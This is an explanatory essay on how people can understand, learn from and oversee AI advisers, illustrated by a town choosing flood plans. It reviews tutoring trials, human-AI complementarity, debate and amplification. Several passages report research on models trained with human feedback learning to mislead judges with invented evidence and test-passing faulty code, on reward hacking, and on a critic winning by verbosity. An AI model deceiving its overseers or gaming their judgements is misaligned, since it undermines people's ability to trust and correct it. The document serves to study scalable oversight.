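Each entry answers seven questions about a goal: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links the goal to the broader ones it serves, and "how" links it to the steps for reaching it, so the entries form a network. The record also includes a history of changes and shows which goals a person has endorsed and which the system has only inferred. The town's record might include "keep the old neighbourhood together", which the council endorsed in March, linked up to "let people grow old among friends" and down to Plan D. The system might also infer "prefers the cheapest option" from ten years of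 votes, and the council could delete that inference.

When a user makes a request, the system retrieves the relevant goals and uses them to shape its answer. If a goal materially changes the answer, the system should show the connection so that the user can correct it. For example, if the user asks for a cheaper site, the system might warn that the site has room for only 90 households.

Inferring goals from documents and votes is a weak point, because these show what people have done, whereas a goal concerns what they want next. A system can therefore explain the past accurately and still get the goal wrong. Asking people to confirm every change would solve this but soon exhaust them. Molinaro and colleagues favour a mixture in which the system suggests goals and people revise and endorse them. They cite a study by Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had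 set themselves than on AI-written ones, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. In a busy council, though, people could end up approving suggestions with a click and little thought, and the system's guesses would then be recorded as the town's wishes.

The proposal draws on research on people's goals and on prototypes for parts of the job, but the complete record is untested. Molinaro and colleagues point out that a system may not act on a record even if it is accurate, and that an employer could use such records to monitor workers.

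Records also have to make sense to newly elected councillors. Zhu and colleagues would test a handover by asking the incoming group to explain the scope of what it is taking on, find the right specialists and identify open questions. Councillors who can recite "keep the old neighbourhood together" but can't say why the town rejected the barrier don't understand the entry.

### Building tools in place of agents

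So far the tools have left the final decision to people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI development as a whole should keep that decision with people. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. He would use legal liability, regulation and limits on computing power to prevent that combination, and build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties. A system that plays Go is highly intelligent but narrow. An "oracle" that answers questions on any subject can be both intelligent and general, provided it does not act on its own.

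Aguirre argues that people can control an AI system only if they are closely involved in what it does and do not delegate key decisions to it. When the system acts by itself, he also requires a guarantee limiting what it can do, meaning a probability of failure and a good reason to believe that number. He hopes mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide such reasons. He would also build more capable systems by combining several limited ones that communicate in ways people can follow, even if another format would be more efficient.

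He mainly argues that people would lose surprisingly little, because scientists with powerful tools could still make most of the discoveries that an autonomous AI scientist would, only later. He admits that the delay would do harm, since some cures would also come later. But humanity could still decide to build more autonomous systems once it knew how to do so safely, whereas it might not be able to reverse a disaster.

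However, the boundary is hard to maintain. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a highly general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society could manage even the tools.

Even if the town's AI system were only ever a tool in Aguirre's sense, and did nothing except propose plans, the council could still slide into approving whatever it proposed. Aguirre's first condition forbids this, but limiting the machine's autonomy does not make council members read the branches. He is aware that tools can steer their users, and expects companies to use AI assistants for persuasion and advertising. He proposes assistants with a fiduciary duty, the kind of legal obligation that requires a lawyer to put a client's interests first.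 In the town, that would argue for giving residents an assistant independent of the company behind the flood proposals, and letting that assistant choose which consequences to show them first.

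## Teaching people what the system knows

An assistant that only shows people the consequences of a plan has to do so again for every new plan. If residents of the flooded town learned why a marsh weakens some storms and barely affects others, they could judge a plan that the system had never simulated, or think of one themselves. When hydrologists already know the reason, teaching it is ordinary education. It is less clear whether people can learn something that only the system has detected, such as a pattern across thousands of storms.

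### A test of whether people have learned

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes a standard for learning programs that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states its hypotheses and explains them, and an ultra-strong learner can teach them to a person. By this standard, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a weak learner, and so are most modern machine learning systems.

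People can learn a good deal from examples without any explanation, so a fair test needs a second group that studies only the examples. Researchers measure the effect of an explanation as

E = τ_ex − τ_h

where τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation and τ_h is the average score of people who studied the data alone. Both groups answer new questions with their study material out of sight. Suppose residents who study the records of fifty past floods can then predict 60% of new cases, and residents who study the system's explanation can predict 70%. E is 10 points, and the system passes if chance is an unlikely reason for the gap.

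E can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) tested explanations of simple two-player games and found that they helped only within a "cognitive window". Outside it, people given explanations did significantly worse than people who learned alone. People are better off without an explanation if following it takes more effort than solving the problem.

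*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. Later successes relied on explanations that experts built by hand for each subject, and Ai and colleagues tried to automate this work. A program learned a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, language models turned the strategy into plain English explanations, and other language models graded them. The researchers then checked the best explanations for errors.

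The strategy is to choose the test that splits the suspect parts most evenly. With eight suspect parts, a test that separates four from four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from seven gives only about 0.54. The same strategy helps to find a clog in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers tested people on those tasks too.

The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 had studied alone, 62 had read the language models' explanations and 42 had read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Yet the models acting as judges had rated the automated explanations above the hand-built ones that had successfully taught people in earlier studies.

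The researchers also analyzed the 56 people who had started best. In this group, the experts' explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with studying alone, while the automated ones made no detectable difference. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the planned comparison had found nothing, so the result needs to be replicated. It does fit the idea of a cognitive window, because the experts wrote little more than the central rule, while the models wrote at length and the grading criteria included depth and level of detail. Newer language models may well write better lessons than the ones in the study, which date from early 2025, but a developer who picks lessons by asking another model to grade them could make the same mistake of rewarding detail.

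### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts in circuit testing already knew the right strategy, but in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people something that nobody knew. They worked with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues (2025) call the result a proof of concept.

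AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had rated worse. They looked for a concept vector v, a list of weights, that gave the preferred continuation the higher score at each step:

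minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ holds the activations at step t of the better continuation, and z⁻ₜ holds those of the worse one. A score is the sum of each activation times its weight. If the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the better continuation and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one, the weight vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it picks out something the better continuation has more of. When the better continuation succeeds by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

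The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so the vector singles out a few activations. The problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Nobody has to label the positions or guess in advance what the concept is. The researchers chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since the stronger one had presumably learned something late in its training.

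A vector found in this way may describe a single position, or something that every strong player knows. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to a network first. They collected positions that were examples of it, and as the student they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version less than 20% of the time. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

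To check for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from the patterns in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts. They began by solving four puzzles per concept, then studied the continuations AlphaZero chose for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no explanation in words and did not tell them which puzzles shared a concept.

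In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated to that square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade human players learn to avoid. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

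| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Altogether the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. Comparing the concepts with one another, using the published counts, gives a standard error of at least 0.3. With that larger error, the gain would probably still be more than luck, but the evidence would be weaker.

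The bigger problem is that the study had no human control group. The researchers compared their network students with others trained on random positions, but no grandmasters spent the same hours on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The study therefore can't show that AlphaZero passes Michie's test. The grandmasters may have got used to the puzzles or realised that the answers would be strange, and the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have come to expect strange answers, but think this matters less for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. Each grandmaster also saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, including repeats.

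Even a clean result would not show how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. Finding the right move in a new position shows that a player can predict, which is one part of understanding, but not that the player can explain the idea or tell when it is wrong. The researchers themselves struggled to put the concepts into words, and mapped their links to familiar ones, such as control of space, to understand them better. One grandmaster did seem to grasp the reasons. The player explained which opposing move the quiet queen move prevented and what it prepared, while calling the follow-up "not natural".

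It therefore seems likely that people can learn some of what only a machine knows. How much they can learn is less clear, because the grandmasters rank in the top 0.004% of players and saw only concepts that had already passed two strict filters. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could recognise human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which drive its best play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. People might still be able to learn what the deeper layers encode, but a teacher may not be able to explain it using ideas the student already has.

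### Tutors that give hints and tutors that give answers

Somebody already knows most of what a council needs to learn, so trials of AI tutors in schools and universities are more relevant to it than chess is. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest warning. It describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey were randomly given different kinds of help. According to PsyPost, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

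One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only its usual materials. During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, because many had relied on it too heavily. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm, but pupils who had used it did not make comparable gains when they worked unaided.

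A council that looked only at how well its members discussed the plans while using the assistant would have preferred either tool to none. It would have discovered the harm to their unaided ability only by seeing how they did without the assistant.

Kestin, Miller and colleagues got a much better result in an introductory physics course at Harvard (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024; published in a journal as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). In their randomised crossover trial, each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in class. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor. Average scores after the lesson were 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 with the class (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

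The tutor also differed from an ordinary chatbot. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that it encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and that Kestin had supplied it with the feedback notes he planned to use in class. The researchers recommend such tutors for introducing difficult material, which leaves class time for harder problems and group work. The advantage might not last, though. Zhu and colleagues point out that learning scientists have long distinguished between doing well right after a lesson and lasting learning.

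Both successful designs made the learner do some of the work and gave the model material from a teacher who knew the subject and the students. Neither trial varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. The teachers' material may matter less now than it did in 2023, when language models often made mistakes in school mathematics. Having to try first should matter just as much with a perfect model, and perhaps more, because a tutor that is always right gives students even less reason to work anything out.

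Better models have not yet made an obvious difference to how much students learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used newer and older versions of ChatGPT. It suggests this is because the tasks rarely needed anything the older versions couldn't do. That reason wouldn't apply to a flood forecast, where the newer system may be the only one that can produce the right answer.

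The evidence on practical skills is similarly mixed. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools trials in which people learned simulated surgery. On one measure of skill, learners did equally well with AI tutoring and with human experts. On another, they did slightly better with the AI, but a single study with serious flaws accounted for about 80% of the weight in that result. Learners using the AI also reported more extraneous load, which is mental effort that goes to distractions instead of the lesson.

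An assistant can also aim for both good decisions and learning. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Buçinca and others that optimised decision support for both, and found that the gains in learning were less consistent than those in accuracy. This is plausible because showing someone the right answer improves the next decision at once, while withholding it may worsen that decision in order to improve later ones. The town can accept this trade-off in a rehearsal in March, but hardly on the evening of the final vote.

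The people who prepare the lessons can rely on AI too. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a draft paper released in June 2026, reports an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey, according to FutureEd, an education think tank. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, who also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, thinks that teachers were using AI to produce homework, notes and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results were not good enough. In the town, the equivalent would be an official who asks the system to write the residents' briefing and passes it on unread. The briefing would then lack the equivalent of the teachers' material that made GPT Tutor work, and it might be that nobody at the meeting would notice.

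### Fitting the lesson to the learner

If an explanation helps one person and burdens another, an AI system that teaches has to find out which person it is talking to. A human tutor does this by asking questions and watching where the student goes wrong. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues have proposed that language models should do the same, an approach they call agentic interpretability. Interpretability researchers usually examine a model's internal parts. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with the user, estimates what the user knows, and uses that estimate to help the user understand the model.

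The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not try a move of their own and see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this ability so that players could find out why AlphaZero had rejected their ideas. For a resident, it might be the most useful part of the lesson. If she heard that wetlands would protect her street, she might ask, "Then why not plant twice as much?" Her question would show that she thinks protection grows steadily with the width of the marsh. A good tutor would then ask her what happens once the marsh is under water, and would skip the chapter on tides, which she already understands from forty years of fishing.

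There is little evidence yet that language models can track a learner this well. Ai and colleagues cite research that found these models have no explicit representation of people's mental states, and propose building a separate statistical model of how people learn a strategy. It would estimate which strategies a person is likely to learn alone and which need an explanation, so the tutor could keep each lesson inside the cognitive window.

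Zhu and colleagues warn that personalisation can become persuasion or surveillance. An assistant that knows which example will help this resident understand the marsh probably also knows which example will make her want it. Kim's method relies on the model's cooperation, so it is better suited to honest models than to ones that might be deceiving people. Assuming the town's system is honest, deception is not a concern, but a tutor might still steer people simply because developers had trained it on lessons that residents liked.

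### Teaching without an answer key

Physics problems have right answers, and in chess a plan eventually wins or loses. For a flood plan, the obvious substitute is the system's own forecast. A tutor could ask a resident how Plan C would fare if the sea rose faster than expected, wait for her answer and then run the simulation. Like the Harvard tutor, it would make her try before seeing the answer. But her score would measure how well she agreed with the system, so if the system were wrong about slow storms, she would be marked correct for making the same mistake.

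Some parts of the subject can be tested against answers that don't come from the system. The town has records of past floods, and next winter tide gauges will measure how much the existing marsh lowers the water. A tutor can use these cases to teach the causes, then test residents on storms they haven't studied. The results would at least show whether residents had learned something true about marshes.

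It probably makes sense, then, to teach residents concepts they can use on many questions, and to spend less time drilling them on particular forecasts. In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, Davies and Sankar (2026) work out when this is worthwhile. Their example is a farmer who wants to know the effects of two fertilisers but can run only one trial. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can use them together and learn about both. If he doesn't, he has no reason to think he can learn about one from the other.

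In their model, each effect has variance σ², a measure of how uncertain the farmer is. The two effects have correlation ρ, and the trial has noise with variance σ_u². One well-chosen trial then reduces his average uncertainty by

(1+ρ)²σ⁴ / (2[(1+ρ)σ² + σ_u²])

A farmer who doesn't know about nitrogen reasons as though ρ were zero. If σ² and σ_u² are both 1 and ρ is 0.8, a farmer who knows about nitrogen can expect to remove 0.58 of an initial uncertainty of 1, while one who doesn't can expect to remove only 0.25. The concept is more useful when a few common causes explain most of what happens. It is no use when data are unlimited, because the farmer can then measure everything directly.

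A council is much closer to the farmer with one trial, because it has a few evenings and can ask perhaps a dozen questions. Suppose residents learn that a marsh slows the water but can't hold it back indefinitely. They can then see that the length of a storm matters as well as the height of the water, and use one of their questions to ask about a two-day storm. The answer would help them judge every plan that relies on marsh, including plans nobody has drawn up yet.

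Davies and Sankar also report an experiment in Uganda, where farmers given both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers given data alone. This is close to the comparison Michie's test requires, and it took place outside a laboratory. But the researchers could assume that the farmers wanted more profit, whereas the town's residents are still working out what they want. A tutor that marked the residents' choices right or wrong would be setting the goal for them.

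The town could still test its tutor by randomly assigning half the residents to lessons and the other half to reading the same documents, then asking everyone about a change to the plans that neither group had seen. Residents would earn credit for predicting effects that the records can confirm, and for raising a consequence that the official summary had left out. Which plan they preferred wouldn't affect their scores, so the woman who would rather put up with a wet floor than leave her street could still score highest.

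## Judging an explanation one could not have produced

The town tests residents on what they can predict. Ordinary council meetings have no such test, and members vote when they feel they have understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described how unreliable that feeling is, and called the problem the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts their finding that people thought they knew how bicycles and zips work, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the mechanism in detail.

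Hearing someone else's explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which even a scientifically accurate video led learners to overestimate their understanding, and suggests following such videos with tasks that expose the gaps. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a similar result from Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had read an AI system's explanations felt they understood its behaviour but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

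The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett extended the worry to science in a 2024 *Nature* article. They warned that researchers who rely on AI tools may believe they understand more than they do, and may not notice when a few methods and questions crowd out the rest. A council could make the same mistake if it studied every plan its software can model and assumed there were no others.

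### Knowing when to overrule the machine

An explanation should at least help people tell good advice from bad. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 studies to see whether people and AI systems do better together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

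People with AI help did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI alone, and lost 0.54 when the AI alone did better.

A strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules it on ten. If she picks those ten at random, she will on average spoil nine right answers and fix one wrong one, leaving 82 correct. To beat the AI, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, and its mistakes become harder to find as they become rarer. The AI's explanations help her only if those for wrong answers look different from those for right ones.

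More capable AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second comparison is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers for each stage of the agents' work. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies. Both results favour deferring to the AI on questions of fact where it is clearly better.

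Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. "Synergy" here is the human–AI combination's score relative to the better party alone. Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

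| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. Explanations without feedback were therefore associated with a clear loss. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain, but the interval includes zero and the estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes. The difference between the two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

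The evidence is correlational. None of the studies varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the result did hold when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study characteristics one at a time. They plausibly suggest that feedback lets people check an AI system's reasons against what happened and learn which ones to trust. In three studies with data on individual questions, people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This skill is useful, but it is closer to knowing when to defer than to understanding.

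### Outcomes that come late, once or never

A council choosing a flood plan can't learn this way. It chooses once, and the storm that tests the barrier may come in twenty years, when half the members have retired. If the barrier holds, nobody will find out how the wetlands would have done. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and the council's feedback is both.

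AI developers face the same difficulty when they train a system to give advice. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people rate advice before they see how it turns out, the system learns to give advice that sounds good at the time.

In an online shopping study in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and then found out whether the product met their requirements. One chatbot had been trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a language model playing the customer gave the ratings. The human participants at first rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5 on average. Once they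 knew the outcomes, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

Simulated outcomes work as a substitute here because the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling. Residents could similarly rate an adviser after going through thirty simulated years of a plan instead of straight after the presentation. This would remove a reason for the adviser to flatter them, but it wouldn't correct a simulator that underestimates slow storms.

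In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely made the models more accurate, but afterwards people accepted wrong answers about the stories 24 percentage points more often and faulty programs 18 points more often. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

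The size of this effect is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered. The model that graded the answers was not given the stories. When they supplied full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and short stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the grades rose. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges often can't read everything either.

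The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary training, but it tested one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human trials, so it doesn't show that the people in those trials weren't misled. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) has since shown the effect more cleanly in mathematics, though with a weaker AI model as the judge instead of people. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

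### Asking another system to find the faults

If the council can't wait for the outcome, it can ask a second AI system to list possible faults in the proposal, with evidence for each. A person then checks them. Checking a suggested fault is usually easier than finding it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which people evaluating summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could read AI critiques.

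People can also judge the critiques themselves. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a small experiment with questions from a Chinese school mathematics exam. A model answered 46% of them correctly. People who criticised its answers reached 53% accuracy, and people who judged AI critiques of the answers reached 56%.

Critics make mistakes too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI systems reviewed papers submitted to a large AI conference. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, but found them more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. About half agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. A critic of the flood plans might list forty objections and put the one about the old neighbourhood 31st,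 where people could easily miss it.

What the assistant shows people also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by AI. They focused on 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. People judged 69.3% of these correctly unaided, and 73.3% with search results and quotations from web pages. When the assistant added its reasoning and verdict, people did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so there was no reliable overall gain.

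Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the others to groups of people who saw only the evidence. Together they reached 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone, so people can improve on the results of a stronger AI when the cases are divided well between them. Once people had practised, however, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided.

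The town could apply this by showing residents tide-gauge readings before the system's conclusion. For a forecast about 2055, though, there is no web page to quote. Looking things up can also mislead people. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In another of their experiments, reading the system's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

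### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more adversarial version in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. They take turns attacking each other's arguments, and a human or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Developers can then reward the winner in training. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so that honesty would become the best way to win. If one system praised Plan B's net benefit, its opponent could point out that the figure leaves out 140 households, and a resident could check that.

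*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results on debate, which were mixed. Short debates in 2022 did not make people more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text the judges couldn't, and more persuasive debaters helped more. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than simply answering the question.

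Two newer trials used judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 with debate, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. A town that wanted only accuracy might therefore replace its human judges, but its residents would then learn nothing from the debate.

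In the October 2026 trial, Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of a language model argued for three turns each, using at most 100 words per turn. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among judges who instead heard from a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

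The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final score was not impressive. The percentages fit 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, they would have got 53 or more right about one time in eleven. Accuracy rose more when the judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, with the share of groups that were right increasing from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another did not make people more accurate.

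Debate may be more useful for training a system than for advising a council. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the system's accuracy held up as training continued. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words, because the judge favoured long arguments and a critic without a limit won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think some exploitation of this kind happens by default, and they acknowledge that a short critique may leave out something the judge needs.

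*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of oversight methods in which debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the system being overseen became stronger. Two copies of one model may also lack the same information. If neither has learned that marshes fail in slow storms, the judge will hear an honest debate that omits this decisive fact.

### Breaking a judgement into parts that people can check

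Paul Christiano's approach starts from the observation that people can judge more if they have more time and help. In his example, given in Davey, an amateur chess player can't evaluate a stronger player's move in a few minutes but could begin to understand it after hours of studying the alternatives. His method, amplification, uses AI systems to do the equivalent of those hours of work.

A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer these, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so that its copies can help with harder questions in the next round. If all goes well, the system improves each round while every answer still traces back to steps that a person could have taken.

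For Plan C, the question of whether the wetlands will keep houses dry might become four questions. How much does a kilometre of marsh lower a surge? How long do storms last here? Will the marsh survive as the sea rises? How high will the builders raise the houses? This partly solves the feedback problem, because the town can check the first two answers against records and the fourth by measuring the houses, although checking the third still takes decades.

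Splitting a judgement into parts also creates more places for error. If a conclusion requires ten parts to be right, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A resident who finds each part convincing may still feel much surer of the conclusion than she should.

The first experiments could not show whether people can split up real problems. In Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a hand-written algorithm replaced the person, and the questions were ones that an algorithm could divide. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people improved the way language models split up questions about scientific papers. The best version answered 69% of a sample of questions correctly.

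Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on a wider range of problems. A language model divided each question into about nine parts, answered them, and gave people the roughly 20% it was least sure of. It then combined its answers and theirs into a final answer. The researchers compared this with people answering the whole question, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual searches, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. Each of these figures is based on only a few questions.

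There was no improvement in spotting deception by an AI system. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting suspiciously while advising someone about a garden, the model broke the task into questions about gardening. None of the questions was about whether the AI was being deceptive, so the people who answered them had no chance to notice if it was.

The flood plans could go wrong in the same way. A model might divide the decision into forty questions about pumps, tides and land prices, but none about who would have to move. Before residents check any of the answers, they need to look at the list of questions and add any that are missing.

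## Cyborg workflows: steering a model step by step

Someone who checks a finished list of questions has to notice what is missing. In a cyborg workflow, she would watch the model write the list and could steer it towards the old neighbourhood at the third question. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher Janus proposed this way of working to speed up AI alignment research. OpenAI was then planning to hand much of that research to automated assistants overseen by people. Kees and Janus wanted the language model to have no goals at all, so that a person would supply all the direction.

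### A model with no goals of its own

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, without the further training that makes a model answer questions helpfully. Given an opening, it calculates how likely each next word or fragment is, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Kees and Janus call such a system a simulator, because it continues a situation the way similar text would, without pursuing a goal. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, since many documents that begin with a question are exam papers.

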